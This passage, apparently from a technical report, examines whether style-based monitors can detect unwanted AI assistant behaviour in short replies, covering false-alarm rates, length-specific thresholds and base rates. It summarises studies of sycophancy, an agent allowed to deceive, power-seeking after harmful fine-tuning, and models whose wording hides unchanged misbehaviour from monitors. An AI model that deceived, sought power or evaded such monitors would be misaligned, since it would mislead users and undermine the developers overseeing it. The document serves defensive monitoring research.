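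Accuracy on balanced classes and power at a fixed false-positive rate can be roughly converted from either one to the other if the scores of both classes follow normal curves with the same spread. The table applies this conversion to four two-class tests. The accuracies in the first three rows and the 22% for Binoculars are measured, and the rest are estimates.

| Test | Accuracy at the best threshold | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
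|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or DeepSeek (Sun and colleagues) | 97% | 99% | 93% | 77% |
| Human or AI, 14 features (Shan and colleagues) | 92% | 87% | 67% | 38% |
| Human or GPT-5.4-mini, 14 features (Shan and colleagues) | 79% | 48% | 23% | 7% |
| Human or AI, Binoculars at 50 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | 67% | 22% | 7% | 1% |

The estimates for a 0.1% false-alarm rate are the least reliable, because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where Binoculars' scores in particular are far from normally distributed. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. A classifier with 79% accuracy would miss most of its targets if the user could tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 non-target texts.

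## Can style show how a model is behaving?

Identifying which model wrote a reply is easier than detecting how that model is behaving. Chatbots from different companies differ in vocabulary, punctuation and stock openings, but a model that has started to misbehave may keep most of its usual style, and it still answers the same kinds of questions. Even different sizes of one model are hard to tell apart, and two states of a single model may differ less.

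Style is also weaker evidence of how a model is behaving than of which model it is. Any stable stylistic habit can help identify a model, whatever its cause, but a habit can indicate a behaviour only if the two tend to occur together. They may not, since an assistant can give harmful advice in the same tone as good advice, or become chattier while its advice stays sound.

### An assistant that drops its cautious manner

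Ding and colleagues, whose six features the worked example used, studied a behaviour closely tied to wording. They chose 12 points in a real coding session of 1,242 user turns. At each point, they gave a model the preceding stretch of conversation and then asked it 25 unrelated questions, such as "Are we friends?" For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, which gave 600 replies in total.

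A judge model rated each reply from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully in character as a cautious assistant), without access to the text that came before it. Replies after the real session scored 0.72 points lower on average.

The six features broadly agreed with the judge, although the single score that combined them captured only 35% of their variation. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the features would give the right verdict on a single reply, so their result is evidence only of a shift across many replies.

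The agreement is also less surprising than it sounds. The behaviour in question is a way of talking, so the two methods measure almost the same thing. The judge's instructions reserved the top rating for hedged replies and the bottom rating for unhedged first-person claims, and three of the six features count hedges and such claims. Ding and colleagues warn against using their measurements to make claims about safety.

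Small samples were unreliable even with a judge that could read the replies for meaning. With five replies per condition, one judge measured a drift of 0.80 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, and another measured a change of 0.20 points in the opposite direction. With 125 replies per condition, they measured drifts of 0.90 and 0.82. For DeepSeek V3, the judges measured drifts of 0.44 and 0.54 with 125 replies, but with five, both measured a change of one point in the opposite direction. Technical faults had spoiled some of the original data, so sample size was not the only cause of the discrepancies.

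The drift appeared only when the question allowed replies to vary. For 21 of 22 models, it was exactly zero on factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" The required format also mattered. The coding session had no effect on the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies when it had to answer with one word or an exact piece of code, but when the researchers asked it for one command with no introduction, it wrote almost 14 times as much after the real session as after the filler. If the hypothetical assistant's reply only gives a shop's opening hours, it may be identical in both states, and then no classifier could tell the states apart from that reply.

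### When the answers do not change

A model can also change internally without much change in its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers.

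Kaplan then asked questions on other subjects. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model would decline resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. Kaplan also measured how far the model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. The table compares each version of Qwen with one trained only on correct answers, and gives the internal change as a percentage of the change in the fully harmful version.

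| Harmful share of training data | Internal change | Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning off | Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same models' answers changed steadily more as the harmful share rose. In a separate test of the version trained on 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to cut the fall from 21 points to 5. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase, and its answers had already shifted by 19 points at 75%.

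Kaplan's instrument uses another language model to classify the meaning of each answer, for example whether it involves seeking extra resources. It does not score style, so the wording of Qwen's answers might have changed even where their meaning did not. But such a change would be hard to interpret, because training on correct medical advice alone shifted the internal power-seeking measure, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. A style classifier might likewise react to any retraining, harmful or not.

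If the answers are the same in both states, more text does not help the classifier. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to catch bad replies, but it is a serious gap for one who wants to know whether the model is safe to run with less reasoning, which operators often choose to save money. Methods that read a model's internal activity can sometimes give earlier warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that sometimes predicted misbehaviour before it appeared in sampled answers.

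Kaplan also calculated how many replies a comparison needs. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the scoring model's errors, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have. With 30 questions in six wordings, the instrument could detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in the other cases. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would require about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

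### Sycophancy

Several studies have tried to recognise a particular behaviour from the text of replies alone. The largest concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, collected 290,460 labelled replies from 17 models:

1. They asked a model a neutral question 30 times, for example whether cleaning up after pets is good or bad. They kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers agreed.
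2. In new conversations, the user expressed a preference for the opposite answer and asked the same question, again 30 times.
3. They labelled a reply sycophantic if it switched to the user's side, and normal if it did not.

The classifiers saw only the reply, and the test topics did not appear in the training data. The researchers also told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a reply, which removed giveaways such as "I like your choice".

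Under these conditions, classifiers that counted words and character sequences had an average AUROC of about 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The best neural classifier averaged 0.70. Suppose its scores for sycophantic and other replies were normally distributed with equal spread. It would then catch about 18% of sycophantic replies if it wrongly flagged 5% of the others, and about 6% if it wrongly flagged 1%.

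Results varied widely between models. The best neural classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the Mistral family but only 0.60 on Gemini, and every classifier was close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna. A smaller neural classifier averaged 0.67 on the family it was trained on and 0.60 on others. Training on nine open models together worked much better, reaching about 0.79 on unseen GPT models. The best classifier trained on GPT replies reached only 0.65, perhaps because its training set was smaller or its test was harder.

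Some of this success may come from content, because each reply began by calling the topic good or bad. A neural classifier that has learned that most people approve of cleaning up after pets could flag a reply that calls it bad without using the reply's style.

### Deception

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) studied replies not much longer than the hypothetical assistant's. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about an invented crime. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, but one had permission to lie. The visitors picked the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 games. A logistic regression using word count, hedges, question marks and ellipses picked it in 75.6%.

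The deceptive agent's replies averaged 71 words, compared with 75 for the truthful agent's. The deceptive agent's replies also contained three times as many question marks, because it often deflected a question by asking another. Choosing the agent with the shorter replies correctly identified the deceptive one 60.8% of the time.

These figures overstate what the features could do with a single reply. Each verdict compared two agents, exactly one of which was deceptive, and drew on five or six replies totalling about 400 words. If the scores were normally distributed and the replies independent, 75.6% would correspond to about 62% on one reply. Hedges, for example, appeared in 30% of the deceptive agent's replies and 17% of the truthful agent's, so a monitor that flagged every hedge would miss most of the deception and raise many false alarms.

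The labels are also imperfect, because the deceptive agent did not have to lie and some of its replies were probably true. The two agents also had different instructions, which may have changed their wording directly. A model that deceives without being told to might not show the same differences in style.

### Fabricated answers

Language models sometimes invent facts, and many detectors try to catch these hallucinations. Simple measures of text do surprisingly well at this, but partly for the wrong reasons. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the length of an answer often predicted hallucinations as well as an elaborate method that samples several answers and compares their meanings.

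Length was also the main clue in *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI models that interpret chest X-rays. A classifier that used length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised it to 0.858. Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to include a false one. But for narrow questions with short answers, the AUROC of length was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, so the overall figure would mislead a developer who wanted to monitor short answers.

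Test collections can make detecting fabricated answers look easier than it is. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), several popular collections pair correct answers with fabricated ones that differ in surface wording, so a detector can succeed without recognising the fabrication. On another collection, RAGTruth, all 22 methods in the study had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

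None of these studies of sycophancy, deception and fabrication reports how accuracy changes with the length of the reply. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes the nearest equivalent, a test in which a detector used between 5 and 160 tokens of surrounding text to decide whether a particular word was fabricated. Performance improved quickly up to about 80 tokens and then levelled off. That figure cannot serve as a minimum length for a style classifier, because the detector used the context to judge the word's meaning.

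### Misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Research on it mostly uses judge models to score the meaning of answers, so it offers little direct evidence about style, but it does show that the behaviour is hard to define and measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so a style classifier trained on one model might not recognise misbehaviour in another.

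A similar problem arises with sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained detectors on models' internal activity. In a Llama model, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when detectors trained on agreement with false facts were tested on agreement with opinions, and to 0.70 in the reverse case. In a Gemma model, the two kinds were much more alike. A developer who groups several behaviours under one label may therefore need a set of examples for each.

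### What else can separate the two classes

A classifier learns any difference between its two sets of reference text, including differences that have nothing to do with the behaviour. The main ones, and the controls that remove them, are these:

| Confound | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Unwanted replies come mostly from a few subjects | Test on subjects that were not in the training data |
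| Prompt | Unwanted replies answer more leading or more emotional questions | Collect both kinds of reply to the same prompts |
| System instructions | The developer's standing instructions change the wording directly | Use the same instructions for both kinds |
| Requested format | One kind contains more lists, code or one-word answers | Request the same format, and test each format separately |
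| Reply length | One kind is longer | Compare with a classifier that uses only length, and match lengths |
| Harmless retraining | Any update changes the model's style | Compare with a model retrained on harmless data |

Matched prompts matter because models misbehave more on some prompts than on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on harmful examples misbehaved more on prompts that resembled those examples. The developer's unwanted replies would probably come mostly from such prompts, so a classifier could learn to recognise the prompts rather than the misbehaviour. Sampling the same prompt many times, as Jiang and colleagues did, can produce both wanted and unwanted replies to it.

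Instructions can change a model's manner even when they are unrelated to manner. When Ding and colleagues added a short exchange about unit conversion to coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the model's average rating for staying in character rose from 1.54 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 3. If the developer collected normal replies under one set of instructions and unwanted replies under another, the classifier might learn the difference between the instructions.

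Length can distort conclusions about whole models as well as single replies. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well again. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

The easiest check is to compare the full classifier with one that uses only the length of the text. If the length-only classifier does as well, the other features add nothing. Length may still be a real clue, since a deceptive agent may write less. But a monitor that depends on length will fail if the developer later limits the assistant to two sentences.

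Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, phrasing, number of turns and length, and cut each reply down to the part that showed whether it was sycophantic. They still warn that subtle differences unrelated to sycophancy probably remained.

### The case for and against

The main argument for a style monitor is that counting words in a million replies a day takes very little computing power, while running a judge model on each one would take far more. A style monitor also needs no access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of commercial models do not have.

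A style-based classifier also avoids some of the disagreement between judges. Across 57 coding sessions, the average drift that Ding and colleagues measured ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points depending on which of five judges scored the replies, so even its direction depended on the judge. Counting words in the same replies always gives the same result. However, a judge or a person usually has to label the training examples, so the classifier inherits their mistakes.

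In Jiang and colleagues' test, two small language models used as judges read the replies without special training and did no better than counting words, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.54. A larger judge, or one that could see the user's question, might have done much better.

The main argument against judging behaviour by style is that a model can change its wording without changing its behaviour. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper, notes that a model may learn to say "I may be wrong" while remaining overconfident. Wording can also change easily. Ding and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5's rating from 1.54 to 2.91, almost the maximum, with a reminder of about 78 tokens. In another experiment, they shifted the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3 32B, back towards that of a normal assistant, but its replies did not become more cautious.

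Whether style is enough to monitor a model depends on the behaviour. If a developer wants to know whether its assistant has become too familiar with customers, wording is most of what matters, and a style monitor is a reasonable choice. Detecting bad advice given in a normal tone requires something that assesses meaning. The developer could still use a style score to choose which replies to send to an expensive judge, provided the score beats the length-only baseline on replies of about 50 tokens.

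## Does an alarm threshold set on long texts work on short ones?

A threshold set on long texts usually doesn't work on short ones, and the error can go in either direction. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that 1% of normal 200-token replies exceed, then applies it to 50-token replies. If normal replies have the same average score at both lengths, the monitor will flag about 12% of the normal short ones. At a million such replies a day, that is about 122,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

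### How the error rate drifts

In the notation of the minimum-length formula, the threshold is z₁₋α standard deviations above the innocent average at n₀, the length at which the developer set it. Scores vary more between short texts, so at a shorter length n the standard deviation is √(n₀/n) times as large. The threshold stays where it was, which is now only z₁₋α√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the average. Janga and Zhan therefore obtain

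false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z₁₋α √(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For a 1% threshold, z₁₋α is 2.33. At half the length it shrinks to 1.64, which gives 5.0% false positives, and at a quarter it shrinks to 1.16, which gives 12.2%. The dependence between tokens cancels out, because it widens the scores by the same factor at both lengths.

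On shorter texts, the false positive rate rises by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. At a quarter of the original length, a threshold set for 5% false positives gives about 21%, four times as many as intended, and one set for 0.1% gives about 6%, roughly 60 times as many.

Janga and Zhan's simulation agreed closely with the formula. When the threshold was set to give 1% false positives on 200-token texts, 12.3% of innocent 50-token texts exceeded it. The monitor caught 55.6% of target texts at 50 tokens, compared with 61.0% at 200. A developer who checked only how many targets the monitor caught would conclude that it worked almost as well on short replies. If false positives were held to 1% at 50 tokens, the monitor would catch only 15% of targets, as calculated earlier.

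### When the average moves too

The formula assumes that the average score of innocent texts is the same at every length. If it isn't, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ((τ − μ₀(n))/s), where τ is the threshold, μ₀(n) is the average score of innocent texts at length n, and s is the standard deviation of the scores at that length.

The average Binoculars score for human text was 0.899 at every length, so only the spread changed. The average log-likelihood for human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. A log-likelihood threshold that flags 5% of human passages at 200 tokens is about −2.77. At 10 tokens, that threshold is about two standard deviations above the human average, which implies that it would flag about 2.5% of human passages. It would flag only about 1% of AI passages at that length, according to the fitted curves.

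Janga and Zhan measured the false-positive rate with a 5% threshold set at 200 tokens, and again with one set on all passages from 10 to 100 tokens together.

| Tokens | Binoculars, set at 200 | Binoculars, set on 10–100 | Log-likelihood, set at 200 | Log-likelihood, set on 10–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
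| 50 | 16.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | – | 5.8% | – |

Length probably doesn't explain all of the drift in Binoculars. The formula predicts 12% false positives at 100 tokens, but the measured rate was 19.1%. The 200-token passages included almost no news, so the threshold may also have been wrong for the mix of text at the shorter lengths.

Thresholds set on pooled passages of 10 to 100 tokens give false-positive rates that average about 5% across the five lengths. Reporting only this average would make the thresholds look right, even though Binoculars flagged more than seven times as many human passages at 10 tokens as at 100.

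Some style measures would shift even more with text length than Binoculars does. The type-token ratio, for example, has a higher average and a wider spread in short replies. If a monitor raises an alarm when the ratio is high, both differences will add false alarms on short replies.

### Setting a threshold for each length

The remedy is to compare each text with innocent texts of similar length. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, did this with conformal prediction, a method that sets error limits by ranking scores instead of assuming a particular distribution. Janga and Zhan's version works as follows:

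1. Divide the possible lengths into bins.
2. For each bin, collect m innocent texts of that length that played no part in training the classifier, and score them. These are the calibration texts.
3. Score the new text, and count how many calibration texts in its bin score at least as high.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by m + 1. The result is the conformal p-value.
5. Flag the text if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

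Suppose the developer has 999 normal replies of about 50 tokens, and six of them score at least as high as a new reply. The p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, so a monitor with a 1% limit flags the new reply.

The guarantee holds because a normal new reply from the same source as the calibration replies is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. Its chance of being in the top ten is therefore 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. A threshold taken from a fitted curve does depend on that shape. When Janga and Zhan fitted a Gaussian curve to Binoculars scores and used it to set a 5% threshold, the actual false-alarm rate was between 1.1% and 3.2%.

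Separate thresholds for different text lengths can also improve detection. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tended to score higher, so a single threshold missed many short AI texts. On one collection, with false positives limited to 1%, Binoculars caught 75.8% of AI texts with separate thresholds and 50.2% with a single one. With false positives limited to 0.5%, it caught 73.3% with separate thresholds and 24.1% with a single one.

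The bins must be narrow enough, as the results for 10 to 100 tokens show. The calibration texts should be complete short replies rather than the openings of long ones.

### How many innocent texts each bin needs

With m calibration texts in a bin, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so each bin needs at least 99 texts for a 1% threshold and at least 999 for a 0.1% threshold. These minimums allow the monitor to raise an alarm, but they don't make its error rate precise.

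The guarantee applies to the average over all the calibration sets that a developer might happen to collect. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how far the rate for one particular set can be from that average. With 99 texts and a 1% threshold, there is about one chance in seven that the true rate is above 2%. Janga and Zhan's simulation at 50 tokens shows how the range narrows:

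| Calibration texts | Central 95% of true false-positive rates (nominal 1%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02–3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09–2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28–2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52–1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64–1.37% |

The relative error depends on the number of calibration texts multiplied by the false-positive rate, so a threshold set for a 0.1% rate needs about 10,000 texts to match the relative precision of a 1% threshold set with 1,000. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction for users who want a guarantee that holds for their own calibration set. With 1,000 texts and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the monitor catches fewer targets.

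On real passages, Janga and Zhan split their documents into calibration and test sets 300 times. The average false-positive rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for all 18 combinations of three detectors and six lengths, against a target of 5%. Rates from individual splits varied more. For Binoculars at 50 tokens, the middle 95% ranged from 3.5% to 6.7%.

The assistant's developer can collect thousands of ordinary replies for calibration, but one in 1,000 shows the unwanted behaviour and isn't labelled as such. If the developer doesn't remove these replies from the calibration set, they will raise a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the monitor will miss more of the replies it is meant to catch.

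### One threshold for different kinds of text

Setting the threshold by text length controls the false-positive rate for a mixture of texts, but not for each kind of text. When the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on 50-token passages, log-likelihood flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles. The Wikipedia passages may be more predictable to GPT-2.

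Wikipedia supplied a third of the passages. If it had supplied two thirds, the overall false-positive rate would have risen from about 5% to about 9% with the same detector and threshold. Similarly, if a product recall led thousands of customers to ask the assistant about one subject, the monitor might raise many more alarms even though the assistant's behaviour had not changed.

Varied calibration data helps only partly. Zhu and colleagues found that thresholds set on one kind of text, such as news or research abstracts, tended to give more false positives on other collections than thresholds set on varied text. But Janga and Zhan used a varied calibration set, and the false positive rates still differed greatly between its parts. The developer could calibrate each kind of reply separately. With five kinds, four length bins and 1,000 calibration texts per combination, this would take 20,000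 normal replies.

### Fifty-word excerpts in Kazakh

In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text published before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman cut human passages, nearly all of 120 to 320 words, to their first 50 words and ran two public detectors trained on English. The share of passages that Fakespot flagged rose from 25.5% to 87.6%, while the share that TMR flagged fell from 81.4% to 14.2%.

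Ozaman also trained mDeBERTa on Kazakh text. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as AI, and 24.4% of the 50-word excerpts. The training data partly caused this difference. In the benchmark, 18.5% of the AI passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so the classifier could learn to treat short length as a sign of AI. Adding training text from two Kazakh models, one of which wrote especially short passages, raised the false-positive rate on the excerpts to 82.2%.

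Ozaman tried two remedies. The first was length-matched training, which shortened half of the human training passages to typical AI lengths and cut some human and AI passages to between 40 and 120 words. The second was a separate threshold for 50-word texts. Because Kazakhstan is moving away from Cyrillic, Ozaman trained one version of the classifier on Latin-alphabet text as well, and used that version for most of these tests.

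| Training | Threshold | Human excerpts flagged | AI excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Default | 24.4% | 99.5% |
| Original | 1%, set on full-length text | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Latin text added | 1%, set on full-length text | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Latin text added | 1%, set on 50-word text | 1.5% | 79.4% |
| Latin text added, lengths matched | 1%, set on full-length text | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Latin text added, lengths matched | 1%, set on 50-word text | 1.3% | 67.3% |

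The threshold set on full-length texts happened to work on short excerpts for the original classifier, but not after Ozaman retrained it to handle another alphabet. A developer should therefore recheck the false-positive rate on short replies after every retraining, even if the change has nothing to do with length.

Most of the reduction in false positives came from the 50-word threshold, which cut the rate from 5.6% to 1.5% without length-matched training. Adding that training lowered the rate to 1.3%, about one fewer excerpt out of 394, and the classifier caught fewer AI excerpts. Length matching was more useful at the default threshold, where it reduced false positives from 26.9% to 13.2%, so it could help someone who has to use a classifier without recalibrating it.

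These rates are imprecise because Ozaman set the thresholds on only 391 human passages. With so few passages, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives has a true rate between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of samples. Ozaman also developed the remedies while looking at the same human test passages, but false positives on short excerpts fell again in a check on separate data.

### Returning no verdict

A correct false-positive rate doesn't make a detector useful, since a program that flags 1% of texts at random also has one. Janga and Zhan therefore add an abstention rule, which makes the detector return no verdict at lengths where it catches too few targets:

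1. Choose the lowest acceptable true-positive rate, for example 80%.
2. At each length, measure the share of labelled AI texts above the calibrated threshold, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for it.
3. If even the upper end of the interval is below the minimum, return "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the bin.

Whether a text gets a verdict depends only on its length, so the innocent texts that still get one are as typical as before, and the false-positive guarantee holds for them. The "don't know" option in the Twitter study depended instead on the evidence in each tweet.

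With a minimum of 80% and a 5% false-positive rate, the rule allowed none of the three detectors to give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, it allowed only Binoculars at 200 tokens. With 30%, it allowed all three at 200 tokens but none at 100 or below.

The rule is lenient when there are few labelled examples. If a developer has ten unwanted replies and the monitor catches five, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the monitor passes a test with an 80% minimum. If it caught 50 out of 100, the upper end would be about 60% and the monitor would fail. A developer with few examples could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed the minimum, but this would mean abstaining more often.

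### The cost of silence on brief replies

Some commercial detectors already don't accept short texts. In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, Masrour (2025) gives a minimum of 50 words and explains that even a typical AI word such as "delve" means little without context. The assistant's average reply would fall below that minimum. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* also recommends a minimum length, after finding that human texts wrongly flagged as AI were most often 34 words long.

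A fixed minimum length can discard good verdicts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 160 human passages of under 50 words and on AI versions of them. Pangram scored them all, with a false-positive rate of at most 2.5% for every kind of text tested. Another detector, OriginalityAI, rejected some of the passages as too short, so the study left it out of the comparison. The sample is too small to establish a rate well below 1%, but the results suggest that a strong detector can work below Pangram's official minimum. Separate thresholds for short texts can control false alarms without discarding any text, so the better reason to abstain is that the detector would miss too many of the texts it should flag.

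A monitor that abstains on short texts could end up judging almost none of the assistant's replies. If reply lengths followed an exponential distribution with an average of 50 tokens, fewer than 2% of replies would reach 200 tokens. A monitor that judged only those would miss any misbehaviour confined to shorter replies, and the lack of alarms could give the developer false confidence. A classifier trained on the assistant's own replies might do better, so the developer should measure its power before choosing a minimum length.

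Requiring 80% power may also be too strict for this purpose. A university investigating one student needs a reliable verdict on that student's text, but the developer only needs to catch enough unwanted replies to discover a problem. A monitor with 20% power would catch about 200 of the roughly 1,000 unwanted replies the assistant produces each day, though the developer would still have to find them among the false alarms.

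If the monitor's error rates are similar to those of Binoculars, it could also raise alarms on brief replies but record the brief replies it doesn't flag as "no verdict" rather than "normal". At 50 tokens, Binoculars flags about 22% of AI passages and 5% of human ones, so an alarm is more than four times as likely for an AI passage. Human passages go unflagged only about 1.2 times as often as AI ones, so the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that a human wrote the passage.

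## What does an alarm mean when the behaviour is rare?

Only one reply in 1,000 shows the unwanted behaviour. If the assistant's monitor were as accurate as Binoculars is on 50-token passages, about 996 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, because false alarms on even a small share of the normal replies would far outnumber the true alarms.

### From error rates to correct alarms

The share of alarms that are correct is called the positive predictive value. Suppose a monitor reads N replies with a base rate of π, a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f. It raises Nπt true alarms and N(1 − π)f false ones, so

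positive predictive value = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to an alarm. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives the odds form, which is easier to use:

odds that an alarm is correct = π/(1 − π) × t/f

The first factor is the prior odds, which are 1 to 999 for the assistant. The second is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times more likely the monitor is to flag an unwanted reply than a normal one.

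The table uses Binoculars' detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. Those rates are for distinguishing AI writing from human writing, so they only illustrate the calculation, and a monitor of behaviour could do better or worse. Each column assumes that all million daily replies are the length shown.

| | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted replies caught | 21.6% | 59.1% |
| Normal replies flagged | 5% | 5% |
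| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| True alarms per day | 216 | 591 |
| False alarms per day | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.4% | 1.2% |

These alarms still make unwanted replies easier to find. On average, someone would have to read 1,000 random replies to find an unwanted one, but only about 232 replies that raised an alarm at 50 tokens.

The same alarm is more likely to be correct when the target is common. If half of the texts were targets, as in many published tests, 81% of the alarms at 50 tokens would be correct. If one in ten were targets, 32% would be correct.

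Lowering the false-positive rate can make alarms much more reliable than catching more of the unwanted replies can. If a monitor caught every unwanted reply but still flagged 5% of normal replies, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. At 50 tokens, the true-positive rate can rise less than fivefold before it reaches 100%, whereas the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

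At 50 tokens, an unflagged reply would be only slightly more likely to be normal than a reply chosen at random (99.92% compared with 99.9%).

### How much text would make half the alarms correct?

If one reply in 1,000 is unwanted, then for half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor must flag unwanted replies at 999 times the rate it flags normal ones (a likelihood ratio of 999). A monitor that catches 80% of unwanted replies can therefore flag only 0.8/999, or about 0.08%, of normal ones.

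The minimum-length formula turns this into a number of tokens. In Janga and Zhan's simulated case, with a separation of 0.25, the formula gives ((3.16 + 0.84)/0.25)²/0.54, or about 475 tokens. The earlier figure of 298 tokens was for 1% false positives, and at that rate only 7% of the assistant's alarms would be correct. Other targets, all at 80% power, work out as follows:

| Correct alarms | Highest false-positive rate | False alarms per day | Tokens needed |
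|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72% | 7,200 | about 320 |
| 50% | 0.08% | 800 | about 475 |
| 90% | 0.009% | 89 | about 625 |
| 99% | 0.0008% | 8 | about 790 |

As before, the strictest targets are the least certain, because they depend on the extreme ends of the normal curve.

The assistant can't make its replies ten times as long just to make monitoring more accurate. In the simulated case, the developer could still get 50% of alarms to be correct at 50 tokens by raising the threshold, but the monitor would then catch about one unwanted reply a year.

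### Showing that false alarms are this rare

A developer who needs a false-positive rate of 0.08% also needs evidence that the monitor achieves it. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent innocent texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so finding no false alarms in n texts rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram 4.1 made no errors on 9,687 human documents, so its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.03%, or around 300 false alarms a day on the assistant's traffic. Gemini 4 Carbon made one error, so its rate could be about 0.05%. Desai and colleagues point out that with errors this rare, the test can't show which detector is better.

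By the same rule, about 3,750 normal replies with no false alarms would show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.08%. But a monitor with a true rate of 0.04%, half the limit, would fail this test 78% of the time by raising at least one false alarm. The same monitor would pass about four times in five if the test used about 24,000 normal replies and allowed up to 12 false alarms.

A sample of 24,000 ordinary replies would contain about 24 unwanted ones. The developer doesn't have to label the whole sample, but someone has to read every reply the monitor flags, so that correct alarms don't count as false alarms.

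The sample also has to resemble the traffic. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires that tests of a method meant for court reflect the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. Pangram's result comes from much longer documents, so it can't replace a test on the assistant's replies.

New material can also raise the false-alarm rate. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the models' release, compared with 0.01% in the main test. Pangram had classified all 812 as human-written, but some may have been AI-written. If none were, a monitor with that rate would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day on the assistant's traffic instead of about 100.

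### The same problem in computer security

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. There are two attempted break-ins a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack.

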